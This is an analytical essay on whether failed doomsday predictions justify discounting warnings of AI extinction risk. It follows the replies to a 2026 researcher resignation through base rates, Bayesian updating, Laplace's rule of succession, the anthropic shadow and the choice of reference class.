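# Discounting AI risk warnings because past doomsayers were wrong: base rates, prejudice and moral encroachment

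## The argument from failed doomsday predictions

Many people dismiss warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity because earlier warnings of the end of the world proved false. The argument is older than AI, and sceptics have also used it against forecasts of famine, nuclear war and the Last Judgment. Its supporters regard it as ordinary learning from experience, while critics object that it holds one speaker responsible for other people's mistakes, and some liken it to a prejudice. Supporters often call people who issue such warnings "doomsayers"; the neutral word is "warner".

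### The warnings of autumn 2026

Many opinion columns made this argument in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on the social platform X on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

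Much of what Coxon wrote was about how the companies behaved. According to Stanciuc, he called their safety work inadequate given the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Many writers then dropped the "more than", as in the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, though Maxwell also reported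 Hubinger's view that current risks are low.

Coxon described what could happen and what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger gave a probability. Neither man predicted outright that the catastrophe would happen. The replies mostly compared their statements with much more definite ones.

### What the replies inferred from the record

The plainest reply came three days after Coxon's posts, in an editorial on the American opinion site Issues & Insights. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) groups Coxon with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the following decade, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. It also cites President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, and notes that proved reserves in the United States alone have since grown by 28%.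 The editors write that they would be concerned about AI if they had not heard "countless predictions" of this sort before, so by their own account the record of past predictions is their only reason for not worrying.

Two details weaken the comparison. Carter's warning was about fuel, and it would not have meant human extinction had it come true. The editors also attribute the words "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" to Coxon at the top of the piece, but in the sentence they later quote, he reports that the people building AI believe it could. This turns his report of his colleagues' beliefs into a forecast of his own, which can then be listed alongside Ehrlich's.

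The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives a longer history in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He starts with the fear after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, then turns to H. G. Wells, who thought the end of all life was near. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and did not believe that anything could prevent it. The Cold War instead ended with scarcely a shot fired. In Mueller's account, people then became alarmed about the rise of Japan, China and terrorism, and, when those threats subsided, about AI.

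He stops short of denying the danger. He calls the concern about AI "extravagant" and "hardly new", but gives no probability of his own and does not discuss the technology. He suggests that people keep raising alarms even after earlier ones prove false, so today's alarm is little evidence of danger. But he also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial on society's ability to restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This is hard to reconcile with his list, because if restraint is part of the reason nuclear war did not come, some of the warnings he mocks may have described a real danger, and heeding them may have helped.

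Mueller also objects that the new warnings are stated as probabilities. Morgenthau was certain and lost credibility as the years went by, whereas people who now give a 10% chance of extinction can claim in ten years that they were "90 percent right". Mueller is correct that survival could not refute such an estimate. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain is not wrong when the day stays dry, and only a long series of forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate. But this also limits Mueller's argument, because surviving the next ten years would not add Hubinger's estimate to the list of failed prophecies.

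In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) likens the AI warners of the San Francisco Bay Area to millenarians, groups who expect the present age to end soon. The only novelty he finds in them is their use of computation, and even that has a precedent. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich predicted that food supplies would run out before the end of the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* then backed such fears with a computer simulation called World3. Ehrlich and the World3 modellers, like the AI warners, extended an exponential curve until it ended in disaster. Recht argues that charts and simulations give such forecasts an "illusory objectivity" and shut out people whose expertise does not count as scientific.

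Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might escape human control, "design documents, not forecasts", and says the desires behind them "should scare us". They draw on conversations with engineers and on speeches by executives, he argues, and the companies concerned are receiving trillions of dollars to carry out what they describe. This is nearly the reverse of a base-rate argument, which would infer from the earlier failures that the AI forecasts will fail too. No well-funded firms were working to bring about the famine Ehrlich predicted, so if Recht is right about the money and the intentions, the AI case differs in this respect from the precedents he opened with.

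Some writers use failed doomsday predictions mainly as an opening. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, the columnist Marc Hyden begins with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly put the end of time at 21 December 2012. Yet he grants that Coxon's and Hubinger's statements sound "quite terrifying". He bases his conclusion that companies should regulate themselves on the cost of government controls and on competition from China, so his argument doesn't depend on the old prophecies.

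### The argument in steps

The reasoning these writers share, in part or in whole, runs as follows.

1. Over the past century and longer, many people, some of them eminent, warned that a catastrophe would soon end civilisation or humanity.
2. Those catastrophes did not come.
3. The present warnings about AI are of the same kind as those earlier warnings.
4. When nearly all past warnings of a kind have failed, the next one will probably fail too, unless something sets it apart.
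5. Nothing known about the AI warnings sets them apart.
6. Therefore the AI warnings are probably false.

The history in steps 1 and 2 is sound for the famous cases, but it does not establish a failure rate. That would also require a count of the warnings that came true, and a writer who looks for failed prophecies will find only those. Mueller assumes the likeness in step 3, while Recht argues for it by pointing to the shared reliance on exponential curves. The argument depends most on step 5, which is also the hardest to establish from history alone, because finding out whether something sets the AI warnings apart requires looking at what the warners say about AI.

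The conclusion that the warning is probably false is also weaker than it appears, because Hubinger could accept it. He puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years at a little above 10%. To count against his estimate, the record of failed predictions would have to show that the chance is well below 10%.

### Base rates, and three ways to discount a warning

Suppose the caretaker of a block of flats took 100 calls last year from tenants who smelled gas, and two of the calls led him to a real leak. The base rate, which is the share of a class of cases in which something holds, is 2 in 100. If another tenant calls to report a smell of gas and the caretaker knows nothing else, his credence that there is a leak (his degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1) should be about 0.02.

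Now suppose five of the hundred callers had worked as gas fitters, and both leaks were among their five calls. The new caller is a retired gas fitter. The caretaker can compare her with all callers or only with gas fitters, and the group he picks is his reference class. His credence that there is a leak is 0.02 if he uses all callers and 2 in 5, or 0.4, if he uses only gas fitters, though five calls are too few for a reliable estimate. If he knows her trade and still treats her as just another nervous tenant, she suffers a credibility deficit, which means he gives her less credibility than the evidence about her supports.

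Base-rate discounting means trusting a warning less because most earlier warnings of its kind were wrong. The caretaker can do this in three ways. He can think a leak unlikely but still check the cellar with his meter. He can doubt the caller herself, including her statement that she heard hissing. Or he can hang up. The replies to Coxon and Hubinger include all three responses, and each needs its own justification.

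The mildest response is to lower one's credence in the claim. The Patriot Post's *Will AI Cause Doomsday?* (2026), for example, says that AI deserves to be taken seriously but that there is probably no need to panic, given so many other doomsday predictions. If the six steps hold, they support this much. Someone who lowers their credence can still read the argument for the claim and take precautions.

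Trusting the speaker less requires evidence about the speaker, or about people who go wrong for the same reasons. Philip Ball (2026) offers some in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. AI insiders' own record is more relevant than Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine, which has no bearing on whether Coxon is honest or competent. Even so, distrust of insiders' forecasts should not extend to everything they say. Coxon also testified to matters he was well placed to observe, such as what his colleagues believe and how competition affects their work. Past doomsayers' failed predictions don't make that testimony less likely to be true, and Hubinger, who still works at the company, confirmed what Coxon said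 about his colleagues' beliefs.

Critics can also distrust the person giving a warning and still accept the warning itself. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave no evidence and that technology executives have been making false predictions for decades. He still calls the threat "very real", giving the examples of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. He objects that exaggeration by untrustworthy people makes a serious danger harder to judge.

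The most drastic response is to refuse to look at the argument. *Doomsday scenarios over AI should not be taken seriously* (2026), an editorial in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, comes close to recommending this in its title, and opens by recalling that predictions of doomsday have gripped, "even entertained", the world for centuries. A low credence does not by itself justify refusal. People often check unlikely things when checking is easy or a mistake would be serious. Someone who refuses to look needs a further premise, for instance that there are too many such arguments to examine, or that ordinary readers cannot tell a good one from a clever bad one.

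### The separate charge of profit

A second argument, made alongside the historical one, is that warners exaggerate because fear sells. Stephen Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that everyone telling the story of doom "is selling you something". Mark O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment capital. George Pitcher (2026) makes both arguments in *AI alarmism is all too human*. He writes that the history of technology is "littered with apocalyptic warnings", and that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill everyone.

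The charge that doomsayers profit from their warnings is different from the base-rate argument and calls for different evidence. The charge of profit concerns motive. If a person would issue a warning whether or not it were true, the warning carries little information, even if no earlier prophecy had ever failed. The base-rate argument applies equally to warners with nothing to gain. Recht, for example, regards the activists he criticises as sincere.

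The charge also fits some warners better than others. Coxon's denial that his fears were a "marketing stunt" is weak evidence, since anyone accused of this would deny it. But he also gave up his equity to leave Anthropic (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), which is real evidence against a financial motive. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and sceptics can say that warning about a product's dangerous power makes it look impressive. A statement that the company has no plan for its central safety problem seems unlikely to attract investors, though.

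### Sound induction or prejudice

Motive aside, the historical argument has two competing descriptions. The first is that it is sound induction, the same reasoning by which the caretaker learns that most reports of gas are mistaken. This description fits only if the earlier warnings resemble the present ones in whatever made them fail, and if the count includes warnings that proved right. It would also help to know why people raise such alarms whether or not danger is near. *AI Apocalypse Redux* (Michael Shermer, 2026) proposes an explanation. An early human who mistook wind in the grass for a predator lost little, while one who mistook a predator for wind might be eaten, so evolution favoured people who see threats in noise. If AI warnings come from that habit, their existence is poor evidence of danger, but the explanation does not apply to warnings that come from measurements of what AI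 systems do.

On the other description, the argument is a prejudice. This fits if listeners class Coxon with failed prophets because of how he sounds, though sounding that way does not predict error, and continue to do so whatever evidence he gives them. Names such as "doomsday cult" encourage this. Prejudice in this broad sense need not involve a social group, so it covers more than what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of hostility to the speaker's social identity.

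A listener may know the true failure rate of past prophecies and still discount a warner's claim more than that rate justifies, or may start with a fair discount and then refuse to revise it when new evidence arrives. One practical check is whether the listener treats optimistic forecasts the same way. Jones's list of failures includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's prediction, fifteen years ago, that a man would be on Mars within ten. Someone who cites the poor record of technological prophecy against Hubinger's 10%, but accepts Sam Altman's forecast that AI will bring "universal extreme wealth for everybody", is not basing their judgment on that record.

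## How much a run of failed predictions should lower belief in the next one

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution and global warming to the list of predicted catastrophes that have not destroyed civilisation. A record like this should lower belief in the next warning. The size of the drop depends on the number of failures, what the listener believed beforehand, and how the list was compiled.

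### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a person how to change a credence when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.1, for instance, is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

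Suppose a listener thinks that prophecies of a certain kind come true either 1% of the time or 20% of the time, and finds the two rates equally likely. She should then give the next prophecy a 10.5% chance of coming true. If it fails, she should lower the chance for the following one only to 9.5%, because a failure has a probability of 0.99 at the lower rate and 0.80 at the higher one, which favours the lower rate by about 1.24 to 1. But these likelihood ratios multiply, so ten failures in a row favour the lower rate by 8.4 to 1 and bring the chance down to 3%, and twenty bring it close to 1%.

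### The rule of succession

This listener considered only two possible rates, but the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace allowed for every rate between 0 and 1 and treated them all as equally likely at the start. His example was the sunrise, which *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) also uses. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days should put the probability that it rises tomorrow at (N+1)/(N+2). *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the general formula as (S+1)/(T+2) for S successes in T trials.

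After n warnings have failed and none has come true, the estimated probability that the next one will come true is 1/(n+2). That is 10% after eight failures and 1% after 98.

If warnings come true at an unknown rate p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1−p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n+1) over all values of p from 0 to 1. The probability of n failures followed by a success averages 1/((n+1)(n+2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/(n+2), the probability that the next warning comes true after n failures.

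A short run of failed warnings is compatible with a fairly high success rate. Even if 31% of such warnings were true, eight straight failures would still happen about one time in twenty. For 98 straight failures to be that likely, the rate would have to be only 3%. A long record therefore refutes the view that such warnings are usually right, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.1% with any confidence. By Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 98 failures should give the next warning a 1% chance of being true, but should also think there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred will come true.

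Davidson thinks the rule's starting probability is too high. He used the rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He counted each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected this result because the rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success. The objection is at least as strong for doomsday predictions. Few sensible people would have given the first prophecy of the end of the world an even chance, so a sceptic can fairly say that the 10% left after eight failures comes mostly from the high starting probability.

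### Choosing where to start

A more flexible method lets people choose their own starting point, or prior. The usual choice for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b act as counts of imagined earlier successes and failures. After n real failures and no successes, the estimated probability of success in the next case is a/(a+b+n). Laplace's rule uses Beta(1, 1). The table compares it with two more sceptical priors.

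| Failures so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 10% | 5.6% | 0.93% |
| 98 | 1% | 0.93% | 0.51% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.091% |

The highest estimate is more than ten times the lowest after eight failures, but the estimates are nearly equal after 998. The right-hand column also matters for the debate about AI, because someone who starts there barely changes their estimate after eight failures, so their low credence comes mostly from what they already believed. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about AGI. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have thought it very difficult before research began, because the decades of failure are not strong evidence by themselves.

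The estimates converge in absolute terms, but not always in relative terms. Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(½, ½). After a long unbroken run of failures, it gives about half of Laplace's figure, even when the two differ by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, deny that Laplace's prior is neutral. Although it favours no rate over any other, it too corresponds to a definite number of imagined cases. They describe a survey of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 150 are faculty and the rest administrative assistants. A reader with a weak prior centred on one half should give the next woman she meets from a university a 31% chance of being faculty. A reader whose prior amounts to 300 imagined faculty members and 100 imagined assistants should say 50%. They argue that both readers are rational,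 and that how morally bad a mistake would be can help decide between them.

Whatever its merits in that case, this freedom can serve either side in an argument about doomsday. A prior worth four hundred imagined cases would let a believer dismiss eight real failed predictions, or a sceptic eight real disasters. Anyone who starts with such a strong prior should justify it to others.

### When the cases are not alike, independent or fairly gathered

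These calculations assume that the cases are similar enough to share one rate. If 90 of the 98 failures were prophecies drawn from scripture and the new warning rests on laboratory tests, a shared rate of 1% may describe neither kind. If only the other eight failures are comparable, the estimate would be 10%, so the choice of reference class matters as much as the arithmetic.

They also assume that, for any given rate, one failure does not make the next more likely, but prophets copy one another. If 98 failed warnings came from eight separate mistakes, each repeated about a dozen times, they are closer to eight pieces of evidence than to 98, and the estimate goes back up to 10%. Recht observes that Ehrlich and the World3 modellers both extended exponential curves. This counts against other forecasts made in the same way, but it also means that their two failures are partly one failure. Predictions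 of extinction overlap even more. If fifty people forecast the end of the world for the year 2000, humanity's survival to 2001 is a single observation that refutes all fifty.

Even the number of trials can be arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without one. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After T years without an event, it gives a T/(T+t) chance of t more years without one, which is 50% here. Someone counting failed prophecies has the same problem deciding whether Ehrlich's prediction of famine is one failure or one for every interview in which he repeated it.

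Finally, the arithmetic holds only if nobody selected the cases by their outcome. Someone looking only for failures is equally likely to compile a list of 98 whether the true rate is 1% or 30%, so the list should not change anyone's estimate of the rate.

### When the danger grows

Laplace's rule also assumes that the rate stays the same over time. Suppose an engineer knows that an old bridge will break under some load between 1 and 20 tonnes, with each whole number equally likely. Lorries cross one at a time, starting at 1 tonne and each a tonne heavier than the last, and before each crossing she warns that this one may bring the bridge down. The first lorry has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking it. After ten safe crossings the chance for the next lorry is 1 in 10, and after fifteen it is 1 in 5, so each failed warning makes the next one more likely to be right. Laplace's rule would instead lower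 the estimate to 1 in 12 after ten crossings and 1 in 17 after fifteen.

The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* argues that technology is like this. It credits Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, with the idea of a "blast radius" that widens as technology advances. An explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities, and at some point the radius may take in the whole Earth. The post accepts the induction from failed prophecies as valid but calls it weak. Its own argument is also an induction from a trend, and a wider blast radius shows that an accident could do more damage without showing that one is likely. But the argument does give a reason to doubt that a rate measured over past centuries still holds.

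Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted trials in calendar years, 8% when he counted them by growth in the total work done by researchers, and 15% when he counted them by growth in the computing power used for the largest systems. The past failures were the same each time. The estimate rose because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to increase quickly, which meant more trials in the years ahead.

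The bridge analogy applies only when the warnings are all about the same growing risk. It might fit a series of warnings about ever more capable AI systems, but not the Mayan calendar prediction, because nothing was building up towards 2012.

### The anthropic shadow

If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. People who look back over such predictions will therefore find only failures, whether the danger was small or enormous. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, uses this point against the argument from failed prophecies and suggests that, for all we know, doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting.

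This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when evidence can be seen only if it is compatible with an observer's existence. Ćirković (2007) gives a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. A catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, has probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. Let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.1, and imagine 1,100 copies of the Earth. The catastrophe strikes 550 of them and leaves survivors on 55. People are alive on 605 Earths, and only 55 of those, or 1 in 11, have the catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. As Q falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit.

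*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had warned that the Earth's long survival gives a "false sense of security", since even in a very dangerous universe any observers would live on a planet that had been lucky so far. On this view, the failure of every past prediction of extinction is no evidence against the next one.

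### Survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this view is mistaken. The 1-in-11 figure is how often survivors would typically find catastrophes in their past if the true chance were 1 in 2. People estimating a risk instead know the record and want to infer the chance, so they must also consider how probable their long survival would have been.

If a catastrophe strikes in half of all periods and kills everyone nine times out of ten, humanity has a 55% chance of surviving one period and about a six-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty. If it strikes in only 1 period in 11, the chance of surviving twenty is about 18%. Surviving twenty periods is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly cancels the bias in the other direction, so survivors who find catastrophes in 1 period out of 11 should, given a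 long enough record, conclude that the chance of one per period is about 1 in 11. For catastrophes that would certainly kill everyone, he compares long survival to a coin landing tails a thousand times in a row, after which nobody should expect heads.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that a person watching a coin could have seen heads, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. The Cold Button Issues blogger makes this objection in reply to a commenter who had offered a similar coin example. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived if everyone on Earth had died. She looks at Earth's long history and infers that its dangers are small. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about that history. Thomas argues that Jack can draw the same conclusion, because the only difference between them is which person each one is, and that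 is not evidence about dangers such as volcanoes.

The answer depends on the disputed premise that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Thomas expects this premise to be controversial, but his reply still seems stronger, because the shadow argument gives no reason why Jack should ignore a fact that Jill may use.

Even if Thomas is right, humanity's survival is much stronger evidence about some dangers than about others. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so they conclude that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.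 They also tested for selection effects, which in their simplest model at most roughly double the bounds, even if intelligent observers usually take an extremely long time to appear.

But these bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. The paper excludes nuclear weapons and mentions artificial general intelligence among the risks that future technology could bring. For dangers that people create, the record of survival is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, and from that record the formula from Sevilla and Erdil gives an 11% chance of extinction in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait, so the 11% should not be read as a forecast. It does show how little 81 years of survival can prove without other knowledge.

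### Warnings of lesser catastrophes

The anthropic shadow doesn't affect most of the famous failed predictions. If Ehrlich's famines had killed hundreds of millions of people, billions would have survived to say that he was right. People would also have survived Carter's oil shortage and many possible nuclear wars. In Ćirković's model, when humanity is sure to survive (Q = 1), the correction factor is exactly 1, so the record needs no adjustment for selection by survival. Someone defending AI warnings therefore can't use the anthropic shadow to exclude Ehrlich's prediction from the record of failures.

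Those failures have a different weakness as evidence about extinction: they bear directly only on how often people wrongly predict famine, shortage or war.

### What a ten per cent estimate would need

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to reach a given probability after a run of failed warnings. Suppose a sceptic has 98 failed warnings that are comparable, independent and fairly gathered. Laplace's rule then puts the odds that the next one is true at 1 to 99. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, taken as exactly 10%, is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. To raise the odds that far, the sceptic would need evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of 11. With 998 such failures the ratio would have to be 111, and with only eight the sceptic would need no further evidence, because Laplace's rule already gives 10%.

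Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 is strong but not extraordinary. A medical test has that ratio if it comes back positive for 88% of sick people and 8% of healthy ones. A listener who knows only about those 98 failures should give the claim a probability of about 1%, while one who has also examined the evidence about AI has to judge whether that evidence is as informative as the test.

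## Which past warnings belong in the comparison, and how they are scored

A sceptic who infers a 1% chance from 98 failed warnings has already decided that those 98 are the right cases to count. The estimate also depends on how the warnings are scored, because some predicted disasters came late or in a milder form, and people prevented others.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1876), in a passage that the blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints. If eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, John Smith, who is fifty, seems to have an 80% chance of reaching sixty-one. But Smith has consumption and comes from a northern climate, and each fact puts him in another class, which may have a different death rate. Venn wrote that every individual belongs to an indefinite number of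 classes, with "no logical grounds of decision" between them.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer should therefore use figures for consumptive northerners aged fifty, if anyone has collected them. Sometimes there are figures for consumptives and for northerners but none for people who are both. The usual view since Reichenbach is that no inference is then possible. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that people can often still draw a reasonable conclusion.

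An AI researcher's warning of extinction raises the same difficulty. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 apocalyptic warnings came true, that 60 out of 100 warnings from experts who described a mechanism came true, and that ten warnings belong to both groups. Those ten could all be true or all be false without changing either total. Someone who knows only the two rates, 1% and 60%, therefore cannot calculate the rate for warnings in both groups without assuming something about how the two traits combine.

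Gathering more detail does not remove the problem. Hájek (2023) notes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that, intuitively, all the evidence relevant to a person's lifespan determines the right reference class, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities. Likewise, a listener who wonders whether a warner's expertise matters needs some idea of how much more often expert warnings come true, which is part of what the record was supposed to reveal.

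People have already disputed which past cases AI should be compared with. A blogger called taw dismissed belief in a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, arguing that beliefs in the coming of a new world had a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared the singularity with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and predicted a new era in which growth would double every week or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would by default kill everyone, replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life. He called this exchange "reference class tennis".

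Yudkowsky did accept that some records predict well. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had with earlier essays. The earlier essays were a good guide because the new one differed from them no more than they differed from each other, and similar causes affected them all. Hanson answered that there is no sharp line between predicting from a record and predicting from a theory, and that what matters is how well grounded the categories are. Yudkowsky's test is still useful because using it means asking why the old cases turned out as they did.

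### Candidate classes for AI warnings

The table lists five classes that could include the AI warnings. Nobody has taken a proper census of any of them, so the counts are rough and cover only well-known cases.

| Class | Examples | Cases | How many came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | Predictions of the Last Judgment | Dozens at least | None |
| Alarms about new technology | Railways, electricity, coffee houses | Dozens | Some, but hardly any predicted extinction |
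| Forecasts of resource collapse | Coal, food, metals, oil | About five | None so far |
| Expert warnings with a stated mechanism | Global warming, ozone loss, the Y2K bug | No agreed count | Many, though seldom as global catastrophes |
| Popular fears that technology will end civilisation | Bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation | Eight before AI | None |

Religious warnings give the lowest rate, well under 5% by almost any scoring method. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, places AI warnings close to religious ones. The essay points out that AI researchers have no data set for predicting a catastrophe and expect a sudden break in history. It also compares the hope of uploading minds into perfect virtual bodies with the Christian promise of resurrection. The author is 95% sure of the parallels but unsure how far they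 should lower trust in the warnings.

That doubt is reasonable. Prophecies drawn from scripture failed because scripture gives no information about the date of the end, and AI warnings don't depend on it. The comparison with resurrection also applies more to the promise of a digital paradise than to the danger of extinction. The lack of data is a more serious objection, but it would be just as serious if no one had ever predicted the Last Judgment.

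Alarms about new technology are also a poor match, because they have mostly concerned local harm. Some Victorian doctors thought that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain and caused madness. New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead wires, and demanded buried cables after a lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires in 1889. Opponents of nuclear power stations have mostly feared accidents and radiation, and credible scientists have not argued that civilian reactors could end the world.

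In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But he was not a particle physicist, and the specialists who examined the risk agreed that there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI, and some of the most prominent fear that it could cause human extinction.

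Writers often cite just one of these episodes, such as the fear of coffee, before turning to AI. A single failed alarm shows only that alarms can fail. People who warn about AI make the same mistake when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's error doesn't show that superintelligence is possible. The coffee example is also not a clear failure, since kings feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.

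Other old complaints came true, but people who grew up afterwards mostly do not miss what disappeared. People recite less poetry from memory than they did before cheap books, and children roam alone less than they used to. A count of failed alarms that leaves out these correct predictions partly measures changes in taste. Including them would raise the success rate for past warnings as a whole, but it would not be evidence about the risk of extinction.

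Forecasts of resource collapse resemble the AI warnings more closely, because they predict large-scale disaster from a trend. After five failures and no successes, the rule of succession gives the next forecast about a 14% chance of coming true. The forecasts seem to have failed for a shared reason. Scarcity raises prices, and high prices reward people who find more of a resource or a substitute for it. People disagree about whether AI has a similar safeguard. It may, because companies want products that follow instructions and so try to make them more controllable. But this corrects only faults that show up while people can still fix them, and the AI warnings are largely about faults that would not show up in time.

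The highest rate comes from climate science. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* cites an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate, so the success rate is 100% if the direction is enough and 59% if the rate must also match. However, the models forecast temperature, which is very different from forecasting catastrophe. A stated mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either, since *The Limits to Growth* had one. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* leaves AI out of this class partly because AI researchers have a history of promising too much, a reason based on their own forecasting record.

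### Eight fears about technology

The most carefully chosen comparison class is in Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay, where he counts popular predictions that industrial technology will destroy civilisation. He leaves out Christian millenarian movements because they expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia. He also leaves out the "coal question" of the 1860s, when some thinkers feared that industry would end with the coal supply, because it made almost no impression on the public.

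By his account, the first such fear took hold after the First World War. Most writers expected increasingly deadly weapons of all kinds to ruin civilisation, and a few singled out the bombing of cities. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do more than any other force to destroy it. In *Man and Metals*, published the same year, T. A. Rickard was less definite and asked whether humanity could still turn back.

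Bombers did attack London, Dresden and Tokyo. But Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Within about a decade, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before the war.

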